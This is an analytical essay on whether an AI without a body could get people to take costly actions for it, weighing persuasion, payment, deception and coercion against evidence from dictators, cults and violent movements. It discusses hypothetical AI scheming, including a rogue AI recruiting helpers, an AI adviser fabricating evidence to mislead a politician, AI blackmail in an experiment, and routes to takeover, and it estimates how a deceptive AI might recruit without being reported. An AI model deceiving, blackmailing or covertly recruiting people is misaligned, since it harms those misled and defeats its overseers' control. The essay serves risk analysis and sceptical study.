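# Could an AI get people to do costly things for it? Persuasion, payment and deception

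## Why an AI without a body would need people

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software and has no body. For at least twenty years, writers on the risks of AI have asked how such a system could affect the physical world if it came to pursue goals that its makers never intended. A common answer is that it would get people to act for it, and those who give this answer often mean that it would persuade them. Persuading someone sounds easy when the favour is small, but much harder when the helper could lose a job, go to prison or die.

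### Where software still needs hands

A program with an internet connection can send messages, move money and operate any machine that somebody has connected to a network. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* points out that people already run factories, direct air traffic, steer robots and perform surgery remotely, so distance alone is no great obstacle. An artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most mental work) could do the same if it had suitable actuators, meaning the motors, arms and valves that turn a signal into movement.

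Much of the world can't be operated remotely because it has no actuators. A remote operator can open a valve that has a motor, but someone has to be there to turn a valve with a handle, replace a failed disk in a server rack, or unlock a door with an ordinary key.

Robots could eventually do this work. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one speaker expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first prototype with all the characteristics of a human worker to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Another replies that manufacturers already make humanoid robots by the thousands or tens of thousands, but that they are "not very useful right now", and suspects the problem is more their brains than their bodies. If so, better AI would close part of the gap. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* is more doubtful. It treats robotics as more than an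 intelligence problem and criticizes forecasts of very fast progress for never specifying exactly what needs solving. *The industrial explosion* suggests that research on some kinds of technology may not speed up until there is more infrastructure for running experiments.

An AI's need for people may be temporary, and nobody knows how long it will last. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, almost no one is working through the real-world bottlenecks to superintelligence (AI far beyond any human mind) in enough detail.

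For as long as an AI needs people, it needs them for more than odd jobs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a rogue AI, one that has escaped its operators' control, would depend on human industry for its energy and hardware. Even an AI that sought only to keep running would need workers in power stations and chip factories. Those workers already do their jobs for their own reasons, so the AI would not have to persuade them. It would be harder to get people to do work that nobody is doing yet, especially work they would refuse if they understood it.

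### Four ways to obtain someone's labour

Suppose a family has a piano to get up three flights of stairs.

- Payment is giving someone money or another benefit in return for the work. The family hires movers.
- Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communication that leaves them able to see what the act will cost. The family asks a friend, who knows what pianos weigh and comes anyway.
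- Deception is causing someone to believe something false. The kind that matters most here is deception about costs, which makes an act look safer, cheaper or more innocent than it is. The family asks the friend to help with "a few boxes".
- Coercion is threatening someone with harm if they refuse. The family's landlord tells another tenant to carry the piano or look for a new flat.

Real requests often mix these. A job advertisement can offer an honest wage and a false description of the job.

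Researchers also separate persuasion from deception in different ways. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sorts influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. Deception is a special case of manipulation, so it counts as a kind of persuasion. This scheme is sensible for studying how chatbots affect their users' judgement but poor for studying costly help, because someone who agrees to a danger and someone who never hears of it would both count as persuaded.

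Their scheme has no separate category for payment. Some payment would count as exploitation, which they define as taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. An example is offering a dangerous job to somebody who cannot pay the rent.

Yet payment may be the easiest of the four for software. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) presents it as the advantage an AI agent has over a plain chatbot. An agent is a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a bank card. With credit card details and an account on a labour-hire platform, it can buy human services. It can fall back on persuasion when a person needs convincing to join in a crime.

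Coercion looks harder without a body, and El-Sayed and colleagues judge AI in 2024 incapable of physical coercion. But an AI can make threats in text. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites an experiment in which an AI system threatened to leak information about a user's affair. The experiment shows that a system can produce blackmail, but not whether a real person would give in or what they would agree to do.

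There is also an economic argument that an AI would often choose to pay. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. To make them it needs zinc, which humans own. The AI moves first and either trades or steals. If it steals, the humans decide whether to do nothing or impose a costly sanction, such as a fine, a cap on electricity and computing power, or the loss of internet access. They do nothing if the theft does little harm or the sanction would cost them too much. If the threat of a sanction is credible, the AI trades because that is the cheapest way to get zinc.

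The paper extends this result to human labour, and to an AI that could use force, fraud or blackmail. This extension is limited because the model assumes an AI too weak to evade sanctions. Evasion is presumably easier with fraud than with theft, because the owner of stolen zinc notices that it has gone, while a deceived helper may never find out. The model also covers only how the AI acquires labour, not what the labour is for, so an AI could pay a fair wage, on time, for work that served a harmful end.

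### What makes an action costly

Signing a petition takes a minute, and the signer usually hears no more about it. If a chatbot got a thousand people to sign one, it would have affected their behaviour, but we would still know little about whether it could get one of them to sabotage an employer.

A high-cost action is one that puts a person's money, liberty, safety, life or conscience at serious risk. Conscience is included because an act can be hard to do even when it is safe for the person doing it. For example, a clerk may refuse to alter a record even with no chance of being caught.

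The true cost of an act can differ greatly from its perceived cost, which is the cost a person expects when deciding whether to do it. Someone who carries a sealed package across a border for a new acquaintance may expect a dull afternoon and get ten years in prison. The true cost of that act is high, but the person deciding thought it was low, like that of the petition. Anyone arguing about what an AI could get people to do has to specify which cost they mean, and much of the disagreement below comes from not doing so.

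It also matters how many people the AI would need and what positions they hold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* observes that in a government or company with a strong hierarchy, influence over the leaders is enough, because they direct everyone else. It gives the example of an AI that persuades a dictator to advance its goals in exchange for technological or political advantages. By the definitions above, this is closer to payment, because the dictator gets something he wants and the AI may need no persuasive skill beyond the ability to make an offer and keep to it. The paper's discussion of persuasion and influence also includes blackmail material and funds as means of influencing people. Writing about AI risk often uses "persuasion" as a loose name for all four ways of getting people to act.

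### Where the claim comes from

One early source is Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (drafted in 2006 and published in 2008). Yudkowsky argued that social skills are part of intelligence, so an advanced AI might be superhumanly persuasive. He thought the word "intelligence" misleads people because it makes them picture a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire chief executive with an IQ of 120, and conclude that success depends on something other than brains. He replied that the executive's advantages are mental too. In his view, people who imagine an advanced AI as brilliant at chess but hopeless with people are applying a stereotype about clever humans to something that isn't human.

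He gave a similar reply to people who say that intelligence is no match for money or guns. Other animals don't use money, and humans had neither money nor guns until they invented them. If that reasoning carries over to AI, a sufficiently capable system would find ways to pay people as well as talk to them.

This argument is about species, and it is strongest at that level. It gives good reason to expect that social skill depends on thinking. It is weaker evidence of how much a given increase in thinking would add to persuasive power, and it doesn't show whether a particular frightened person would agree to a particular dangerous request.

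In the chapter's introduction, Yudkowsky wrote that few people would push a button they clearly knew would cause a global catastrophe, and that the cause for alarm is that people may confidently believe the button does something else. He was thinking of researchers who misjudge the AI they are building, but the point applies equally to a helper whom an AI has misinformed, who could help cause a catastrophe without being persuaded to want one.

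The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers loosely adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), argues that a single superintelligence among humans would do better than a single human among lions, because it would have all of human civilisation around it to manipulate, either socially or technologically. The FAQ is answering the objection that although human civilisation is dangerous to lions, one human dropped among them with no tools would not last long.

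Social manipulation here means understanding the hopes and fears of everyone the AI negotiates with, and matching or surpassing the "charming sociopaths" who win followers without normal human feeling. The *Superintelligence FAQ* offers Hitler's oratory as a lower bound on the harm that a superintelligent persuader could do. It also suggests that a pattern of sounds might hypnotise whoever heard it, while conceding that this seems silly. The technological route is a form of coercion in which the AI takes control of enough computer networks to force humans to bargain, and asks for the resources to build its own industrial base. For payment, the FAQ gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who turned one post on an internet forum into a fortune of billions.

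Hitler's influence is an awkward lower bound for what an AI without a body could achieve through persuasion. He moved people to terrible acts, many of which also harmed them, but he spoke in person to crowds, had a party behind him, and worked on prejudices his listeners already held. It is unclear from his case how much his words would have achieved without these advantages.

### The dispute over the missing step

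Sceptics have long suspected that these scenarios skip a step, because a computer can't move anything unless someone has connected it to a machine that moves. Proponents reply that the AI will be so persuasive that people will do the physical work for it. To sceptics, this treats "intelligence" as being good at everything. A lack of clever recruiters, for instance, does not seem to be what keeps terrorist groups small.

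This is part of a wider disagreement about whether thinking or material resources set the limit on what anyone can do. Those who favour thinking point to online commerce, where a person with a laptop can run a shop while strangers make, pack and deliver the goods, and the owner contributes only judgement about what customers want. Sceptics answer that most people who try this lose money, that the people who make videos about it are the ones who succeeded, and that often the only way to learn whether a product will sell is to buy some stock and see. I think both sides have a point, but the example does show that a buyer can pay for physical work without ever meeting the workers.

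One reply from defenders of the scenario is that persuasion could work because some people would want to help. Companies and governments spend enormous sums on building AI because they want it to change the world, so they are unlikely to ignore what it tells them. The *Superintelligence FAQ* argues that if people sealed a superintelligence in a cave and asked it for a cancer cure, they would manufacture whatever it gave them and inject it into millions of people. This reply is strong for people who believe they are doing something useful and consider the burden ordinary, but it doesn't cover people who know that the request is dangerous or criminal.

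The other reply is that intelligence, by definition, includes being good at such things, so an AI that could not handle people would not yet be the kind of AI in question. One can use the word that way, but it is still a factual question whether the systems engineers build will be intelligent in that broad sense. Whether persuasiveness comes with intelligence is a separate dispute.

Sceptics answer that persuasiveness depends partly on embodiment, meaning a physical presence that others can see, touch or meet and that can act on objects. People tend to trust other people. Some of what makes a speaker convincing may therefore lie outside the speaker's mind, where more thinking cannot supply it. For example, knowing that voters favour tall candidates does not make a candidate taller.

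This dispute has produced three views. The first is that an AI could persuade enough people to act for it, because it could talk to very many and would need only a small share of them. The second is that persuasion rarely gets people to make large sacrifices knowingly, whether it comes from a human or an AI. The third is that an AI would seldom need to persuade anyone, because it could hire helpers or mislead them about what they were helping with.

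## The view that an AI could persuade enough people to act for it

Those who think an AI could persuade enough people to act for it give four reasons: political leaders have done it before, people will trust an AI that is usually right, some people will want it to succeed, and its audience is so large that persuading a tiny share would be enough. These arguments have different weaknesses, and not all of them are about people who know what they are risking.

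### Political leaders as a precedent

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, starts from a disagreement between its author and a friend. The friend held that there is something like an efficient market for power. So many people are looking for ways to gain it that few easy ones remain, and society pushes back against anyone who finds a new one. The friend added that people, unlike software being hacked, notice when something odd is going on and change how they behave. The author answered that humans such as Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte had taken over countries, so a superintelligence could too.

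The AI could choose a human proxy and help him to power instead of ruling in its own name. More realistically, it could back several proxies and put more effort into those who made progress. A superintelligence would probably have quicker routes, so the author doesn't expect events to go this way. The author offers the precedent as a lower bound on what persuasion can do.

One objection is that even dictators had to work around other powerful people. The essay replies that dictators still had as much power as an AI would need. Stalin got his atomic bomb, and a ruler who can order that can presumably order power stations and chip factories too. Officials might obey a future dictator more reliably than they obeyed Stalin, since AI surveillance would make it easier to check whether they were following orders.

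Luck is harder to dismiss, because Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opening. The essay argues in reply that an AI can also spend years failing, that it could help cause a crisis, and that AI may cause one anyway through unemployment. It adds that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before they carried them out. Such open ambition is rare in the population but much more common among dictators, so it presumably helped them.

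Ambition can greatly raise a person's chance of taking over a country and still leave that chance small. Suppose that one in 1,000 ambitious plotters ever succeeds, compared with one in a billion of everyone else. Ambition then makes success a million times more likely, but if the plotters' chances were independent, an AI would still have to back about 700 of them for an even chance that at least one succeeded. In practice their chances wouldn't be independent, because several would be competing for the same country in the same crisis. Every plotter who failed would also know something about who had been helping him.

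The precedent also shows less about persuasion than it seems to. Like Hitler, the other leaders on the list had the support of organisations and armed men, so an AI that copied them would have much less persuading to do than the size of their following suggests. It would have to persuade an ambitious politician to accept help, and he would already have good reason to want it.

The AI would also have to keep the dictator loyal. Dictators have trouble with subordinates who pursue their own aims, and the essay offers surveillance as a remedy. The AI would have the same trouble with the dictator. Once he is in power, he needs the AI's advice less and has an army that can switch it off.

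The proxy could also be the head of an AI company. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects these executives to be the first targets, because their jobs select for people who expect AI to turn out well and because people are fond of things they helped to make. An AI that had won over such a company could slip spyware into the code its models write for customers, and could reach almost a billion people through chat. The essay names the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its speculation about them rests on little more than their public remarks and the author's impression of their characters. The reasoning doesn't depend on those two people, though. An executive may take no immediate personal risk by giving an AI wider access, so the AI would be asking much less of them than of a saboteur.

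A reader of the essay asked what an AI would do with this influence if it still couldn't run civilisation without humans. Another answered that it would convince everyone that researchers had solved alignment (the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend), speed up the deployment of robots, and take over once it had them. The same reader found it ironic that people would probably also deploy robots faster if researchers really had solved alignment, though without a takeover.

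### An adviser who is nearly always right

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that we should picture a persuasive AI as an adviser whom it is sensible to trust, and who lies on one occasion, rather than as a salesman. Its author runs tabletop exercises that grew out of AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. At one point, the players must decide how persuasive the AIs have become, at a stage when AIs do every remote job better than people and have made AI research a hundred times faster. The author thinks most players guess too low.

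The essay's example is a busy politician whose AI tries to convince him that a longtime adviser is undermining him. The AI first tells him this in its usual helpful tone. Over the next month, his chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work. The politician sees a think tank report, fabricated by the AI, with graphs of how often the adviser's foreign policy advice went wrong. He also gets constituent emails, many of them synthetic, about an issue the adviser had said to ignore. When he asks for opposing evidence, the AI shows him the weakest arguments available. He also remembers overruling the AI on an infrastructure bill, after which his state spent $40 million on emergency repairs.

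He would find it hard to catch the lie by checking. Suppose the AI has told him 200 surprising things and only one was false. Checking them all would use up the time the AI saves him, and checking ten at random would give him a 5% chance of finding the false one.

The corroboration is also weaker than it looks. Six independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to turn up if the adviser is disloyal as if he is loyal, would together multiply the odds of disloyalty by 64. If all six come from one source, they may only double the odds, as a single piece would. If that source would have produced them whether or not he was disloyal, they don't change the odds at all.

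The essay limits its claim to "slightly crazy" beliefs, like this one, and says an AI probably could not convince people that 1+1=3. It also assumes the worst case, in which the AIs are trying hard to deceive people and may collude with one another.

An AI can only mislead people it reaches, but governments are adopting AI quickly. The essay cites US defence secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. Officials might still resist a claim they had reason to dislike, but the essay argues that most of the pressure to believe an AI is unrelated to the particular claim. The AI has been right before, colleagues rely on it, and it can present almost any request as good for a politician's re-election. The author concedes that active suspicion is the hardest thing for the AI to overcome, but expects few officials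 to make the effort to be suspicious.

Somebody harmed by the lie might speak up. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* argues that this would probably not help much, because the AI filters and summarises what the politician reads, and because people cling to false beliefs. Its historical example is tobacco executives, who long maintained that smoking was safe. The comparison is weak because the executives had a financial interest in saying so and may not have believed it, whereas the politician gains nothing by being wrong about his staff.

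A rival AI could expose the lie if it could see it and wanted to. The essay therefore recommends using AIs with conflicting goals to catch one another's lies, and not giving copies of one AI a huge shared memory across government. It also predicts that officials who distrust their AIs will lose out to colleagues who trust theirs and act faster, which would make such caution hard to maintain.

Politicians already have human advisers with some of this influence. A commenter on the essay pointed out that technical experts often exaggerate the threats in their own field or let their politics colour their advice, and that this has not been fatal to democracies. The commenter asked what catastrophic thing an AI would convince people of that a human adviser would not. The author had no particular guess, but suggested that many individually harmless decisions could be disastrous together. The author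 also gave a reason to expect AI advisers to be different. An AI might advise everyone in the building and do much of their thinking about whether to believe it, while a human expert has trouble influencing many decision makers at once and leaves most of that thinking to them.

I think that is a good reply, but it changes the claim. The author was no longer sure that the AI needed to be very persuasive, and the commenter concluded that the danger was people deferring to a competent machine, and that "persuasion" was the wrong word for this. That danger also doesn't require anyone to make a sacrifice. The politician gives up little at the time by distrusting an adviser. Trust could get an AI many approvals and signatures, but the argument depends on the false claim looking like all the true ones, and a request to risk prison would not look like the rest of the AI's advice.

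### People who would want it to succeed

Some people might take a serious risk for an AI because they were on its side. Yudkowsky returned to the subject of human helpers with Nate Soares in the online supplement to their 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence. One page, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, lists paying, blackmailing and tricking people as ways for an AI to get help, and adds that it might get help by simply asking.

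The page's main evidence for this view is that a great many users demanded GPT-4o back when OpenAI turned it off, which surprised some of the company's researchers. The model tended to flatter its users but had not been trying to build a following, and the page invites readers to imagine what a smart AI could do if it tried. In the book's fictional story of an AI takeover, an AI called Sable can get help from humans who think it is their boyfriend and want to prove their love.

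However, the users who demanded a chatbot's return wanted a product they liked and risked nothing by asking for it. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* also mentions language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and one that led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. Software can evidently get people to a given place at a given time, at least when they expect to enjoy themselves. The page also makes a comparison with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, which involved getting people to do dangerous work. But a jailed boss usually has an organisation from before his arrest and a reputation that makes people afraid to refuse him, and an AI starting from nothing has neither.

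*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* treats religion as a mixed precedent for AI persuasion. Converting adults is difficult because they already have beliefs, and the essay attributes most religious growth to other causes, such as high birth rates and military conquest. It expects an AI to do better because a god that answers prayers is easier to believe in, and it takes chatbot-related delusions as proof that existing systems can sway some adults. The author grants that these users are probably more mentally ill than average, but thinks smarter models will affect more people. If adults proved too difficult to convert, an AI could turn to children, as religions have.

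An AI wouldn't need to change the minds of people who already agreed with it. A few people argue that it would be fine, or even good, for AI to replace humanity, and others think AIs may have rights that humans ought to respect. Getting such people to act would be mobilisation, meaning that the AI asks them to act on opinions they already hold. The view that people would knowingly help an AI is most plausible here, because a supporter could understand what they stood to lose and accept it. But people can hold an unusual opinion about AI without giving anything up, so we can't infer from these opinions how many of the people who hold them would risk their jobs for them.

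A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a scenario in which a likeable but not very intelligent AI attracts several talented people who become attached to it. The AI serves as a Schelling point, something people converge on without arranging it beforehand, and they come to trust one another through it. The commenter thinks that even five slightly above-average people with different skills could be formidable if they trusted each other completely.

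The same commenter notes that the most useful recruits, people like engineers and security experts, are often young men and seem hard to charm. Most of the people the commenter had seen declare their love for a chatbot were older, and about four in five were women. This is one person's impression, but it points to a gap in the argument, since an AI could have thousands of devoted supporters and none with the access it needs.

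### A few recruits from a very large audience

An AI might close that gap by talking to many people. If almost a billion people talk to it, one in a million of them is almost a thousand people. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* suggests that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* adds that an AI needs to succeed only occasionally, while humans may have to stay on guard all the time.

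This argument doesn't require an AI cleverer than the people it talks to. Suppose that training a human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year. Each copy could give all its attention to a handful of people. Many of the jobs they offered might be dull, such as renting servers and buying buildings in the recruits' own names, so that the AIs' headquarters officially belonged to humans. In return, the AIs could promise to treat their helpers well after taking charge.

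But a large audience also includes people who will report the AI. Suppose, using made-up figures, that an AI asks 10,000 strangers to help with something plainly criminal, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of agreeing and a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the request. The AI can expect one recruit and ten reports, and the chance that nobody reports it is about 0.005% (0.999^10,000).

A bigger audience doesn't help the AI, because reports grow in proportion to recruits. The outcome depends on which comes first. If ten people report the AI for every one who agrees to help, and nobody does both, it has a 1 in 11 chance of getting its first recruit before its first report. Its chance of getting five recruits before the first report is 1/11 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 160,000. Other assumptions give very different answers.

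| Whom the AI asks | Share who agree | Share who report | Chance of one recruit before any report | Chance of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.0006% |
| People who already sympathise | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 62% |
| Strangers it has first sounded out in private | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 95% |
| Trained staff at a secure laboratory | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.01% | practically none |

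The argument still works if some people are already sympathetic and the AI can identify them. A chatbot might be able to, since people tell it a good deal about themselves. Private conversation could also help, because the AI can start with hypothetical questions and drop anyone who seems uneasy without others noticing. But these chats may not be private from the company running the service, which can keep and search transcripts. An AI that has escaped to its own servers avoids this problem but loses the service's existing audience of almost a billion people.

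Reports also do no harm until someone acts on them. If the authorities followed up only one report in 100, there would still be a 90% chance that nobody had investigated after the AI had approached 10,000 strangers. But a single investigation could end the whole scheme, because once the company had found one request, it would know what to look for in every other conversation. Recruits can also change their minds. If each of five has a 10% chance of eventually confessing, the chance that all five keep quiet is 59%.

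Having many users helps an AI least when it needs somebody in a particular place, such as a laboratory with fifty employees. Even if all fifty were as willing as the sympathisers in the table, at 1 in 100, the AI would fail to recruit any of them about three times in five. It would have a better chance if any of several thousand laboratories would do, but it would then have to approach many more people who might report it.

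Asking people harmless questions first gives the best odds in the table, but it works only if their answers predict how they will respond to the real request. If they don't, the AI must either reveal what it wants and risk being reported, or keep hiding it, in which case its helpers have not agreed to the sacrifice.

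## The view that words rarely move people to accept high costs knowingly

In a 2023 interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the economist Bryan Caplan said that even a superintelligent machine could manipulate people only so far. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed. Caplan then said that "words don't work that way" and that he was confident no intelligence in the universe could "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself".

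Wiblin agreed at once, as most people would, but the remark is easy to accept because its example is so extreme. Ten words is very few, death is the greatest sacrifice there is, and Caplan has no wish to die. An AI that wanted help could talk to someone for months, ask for much less than their life, and look for people who were easier to persuade than Caplan. The remark also doesn't address the worry Wiblin raised next, that machines no cleverer than humans could overwhelm us by their numbers. It does show that there is some limit to what an intelligent speaker can do with words, but not where that limit lies, which is the harder question.

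### A scale of persuasive power

One sceptic has tried to find the limit by sorting persuaders into five levels, with the fourth split in two.

| Level | What the persuader could get you to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Accept a well-supported idea that it is explaining, but not much that a good salesman or a friend could get from you |
| 2. Ordinary human | What the best car salesman at the local dealership could, or someone you know who badly wants something |
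| 3. Charismatic leader | Devote your life to a cause you would never have chosen, as the most persuasive people in history have got others to do |
| 4a. Charismatic leader at scale | The same, but with a great many people at once and a separate approach for each |
| 4b. Hypnotic | Some things you would never normally do, by means that nobody understands |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Anything your body is capable of, such as picking up an axe on hearing a certain noise |

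The sceptic thinks AI has already reached the first level and would be surprised if anything above 4a were possible. On this view, superpersuasion, the ability to persuade people better than the most persuasive humans can, would come from reaching more people and tailoring the message to each, not from a new kind of influence over any one of them.

The main reason for this view is that a speaker has few ways to affect a listener. A chess program far better than any human will still lose to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces. Similarly, an AI limited to 500 words may be unable to get a mediocre human to do something terrible, however well it chooses those words.

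Hypnosis is the nearest thing people have to the level above, and it is weaker than its reputation suggests. It works on suggestible people who are ready for it, it doesn't get them to harm themselves or others, and they may only be playing along. The sceptic compares it to selling a car, which is routine if the buyer wants one but close to impossible otherwise. If hypnosis is like that, understanding it better might not help with unwilling people.

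Arbitrary control looks harder still. There must be some state of your brain that would make you pick up the axe, but a persuader would have to identify that state and produce it using only words or sounds. Scientists have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they had to put proteins into the animals' brains and shine light directly on them. A seizure is also a breakdown of coordination, which is probably much easier to cause than a coordinated act. Researchers can make an AI model give a chosen output by finding an odd input that triggers it, but this is easiest when they know the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and nobody has the equivalent for a person.

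Prisons are further evidence that persuasion has limits. Inmates have years to try to persuade their guards and strong reasons to do so, yet few talk their way out. Those who disagree cite the AI-box experiments, in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and tried, in writing, to persuade another person to let him out. Some people did let him out, but they knew they were talking to Yudkowsky and that no AI would escape, so they had little to lose.

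Even within the sceptic's limit, an AI at level 4a could get many people to devote their lives to a cause, which is a high cost that people often accept knowingly. The case that people would resist therefore depends on whether the third level is a skill at all, which the sceptic doubts. Rasputin had great influence over the last tsar and tsarina of Russia, but they were unusually vulnerable. They believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, and the tsarina was a foreigner with few people to turn to. Others at court were not won over, and some of them murdered him. If charismatic leaders owe their power to situations like this, copying how they talk would not reproduce their influence.

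Tailoring the message to each listener may not add much either. Advertisers, churches and political campaigns already divide their audiences into groups, and the sceptic doubts that using more than about a hundred groups would make much difference. This is a guess, and it would be more credible if someone had tested it on requests to give something up.

### Why people should be hard to talk into ruin

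Evolution is one reason to expect these limits. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion*, a GPT-3-era essay that draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, argues that our ancestors gained by manipulating others and by resisting manipulation themselves, so natural selection should have removed most of the easy ways to control someone. Barnes concludes that someone we have no reason to trust should rarely be able to change our important actions in a short conversation. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes a similar argument in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020).

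People have to believe some of what they are told to learn from others, but anyone who believed everything would soon lose their food or their life. It therefore makes sense to demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose acting on a claim gains you *b* if it is true and loses you *c* if it is false, and you think it has a probability *p* of being true. You gain on average only if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means that *p* must be greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). That threshold is 50% if you could lose as much as you could gain, and 99% if you could lose 99 times as much.

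Few strangers deserve that much confidence, but the AI adviser described earlier, which told one lie among 200 surprising claims, would deserve 99.5%. Someone who followed this rule would act on its advice even when he stood to lose almost 200 times what he could gain. Evolution may have made people careful with strangers but left them vulnerable to a machine that has been right all year.

The argument also depends on the speaker being human. Our ancestors never met a speaker who could try a message on millions of listeners and keep whatever worked. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI, after which each person could report what they now thought. She notes that this is an imperfect way to train a persuader, because people may not really believe what they say just after a conversation, and it is harder to find out whether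 they later act differently.

So far, short attempts at political persuasion have achieved little. Barnes reports that canvassing in the United States seems to have small effects, if any, and that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The studies of propaganda and misinformation she looked at often found effects of only one or two percentage points of vote share. Most involved very little exposure, sometimes a few minutes of television a week, so they don't show what a much longer effort would do. She also mentions MKUltra, a secret American research programme on mind control that had little success, though her impression is that it wasn't run very carefully.

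Changing what people say they believe may be easier. Barnes distinguishes beliefs that guide people's actions from those they profess mainly to show which group they belong to, and expects the second kind to be easier to change but less important. Mercier likewise argues that false beliefs spread most easily when acting on them requires little sacrifice. For example, a great many Americans said they believed the 2016 "Pizzagate" rumour that a pizzeria in Washington was involved in the sexual abuse of children. Anyone who was sure of this had good reason to do something drastic, and one man went in with a rifle to look for the children, but almost all the other believers did nothing like that.

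Sceptics can't simply dismiss that man, because things he had seen online led him to take an obvious risk with his life and liberty. But he was also badly wrong about what he would find, so he is a poor example of someone who accepted a cost fully knowing what he was doing.

Barnes herself thinks that persuasion may not stay as weak as it has been in short attempts, because persuaders have mostly lacked time. Friends and partners probably influence us far more than advertisements do, but each of them can spend time with only a few people. An AI companion could spend as much time with each user as a spouse does. Barnes gave a 30% chance that, well before AGI, it would be possible to build a companion with even odds of forming an emotional bond with any given person within months and influencing their opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. She gave a 15% chance to an AI with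 even odds of becoming the source a person trusted most, even after the person was warned that it might be lying. She called these numbers "very made-up".

Even an AI companion would mostly be changing people's opinions. Many people have come to share their spouse's politics, but most spouses would find it much harder to get their partner to commit a serious crime.

### How few people join violent movements

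Violent movements test whether words can persuade people to make great sacrifices, because they ask for those sacrifices openly and can use the internet to reach almost anyone. In *The Missing Martyrs* (2011), the sociologist Charles Kurzman asked why there are so few Muslim terrorists, using surveys, interviews with supporters and opponents of extremism, and the extremists' own documents and websites. In an interview about the book in The Christian Century, also titled *The missing martyrs*, he pointed out that terrorists complain on their websites that Muslims have failed to join them.

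According to Deseret News' *Why are there so few Muslim terrorists*, Muslim extremists had murdered 123 people in the United States since 11 September 2001, or about one in 2,000 of the more than 240,000 homicides.

Deaths are only a rough guide to recruitment, since one recruit may kill dozens and another nobody. But a lack of means is unlikely to explain the low number. Kurzman describes how Mohammad Taheri-Azar, a recent graduate of Kurzman's university, drove a rented car towards a crowd of students there in 2006, planning to kill as many as possible. Anyone who can rent a car could attempt this, and the police can do little to stop someone who tells nobody beforehand. If many people were willing, there would be many more such attacks.

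The militants also had advantages an AI starting from nothing would not have. They could appeal to a religion their listeners already held and to anger their listeners already felt about wars. Even so, most Muslims rejected their goals and methods, and the militants lost more support with each bombing.

Still, a low rate of recruitment is less reassuring when the audience is as large as a popular chatbot's. The first edition of *The Missing Martyrs* also came out before Islamic State attracted tens of thousands of foreigners to Syria and Iraq, and Kurzman updated it in 2019 to cover that period.

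### Aum Shinrikyo's inner circle

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo is probably the hardest case for sceptics to explain, because its recruits included educated people who knowingly did terrible things. In March 1995, members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. An encyclopedia entry, *Aum Shinrikyō*, puts the movement's peak membership at about 1,000 people who had renounced the world to join full time, another 10,000 lay members in Japan, and more than 20,000 members in Russia.

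Few members of Aum Shinrikyo knew about the weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) found in *Aum Shinrikyo* that the leaders did most of the weapons work themselves, which helped keep it secret. The study's publisher, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2011), describes it as based on interviews and correspondence with former leaders. These witnesses knew the organisation well but had reasons to present their own part in it favourably.

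The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records that courts convicted over 100 members of murder, making illegal weapons and other crimes. That is about 1% of the Japanese membership. The great majority never had the chance to accept or refuse a part in the killings, so the size of the movement is weak evidence of how many people its founder, Asahara Shōkō, could have talked into violence.

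Once the police began making arrests and senior members began to confess, between 80 and 90% of Aum's members left. Many were presumably horrified. Others may have left because belonging to the group had suddenly become dangerous and shameful, but that too suggests that most members would not knowingly make large sacrifices for it.

The group was not yet a terrorist organisation when the people in the inner circle joined. Asahara started it in 1984 as a yoga and meditation group with fifteen followers, who knew him as an insightful teacher. In 1987 he renamed it and began to stress renunciation, and some followers left their families to live as monks and nuns. In 1988 he started having reluctant members beaten to make them practise harder. When a follower died during ascetic training that autumn, the leaders covered up the death to avoid a scandal.

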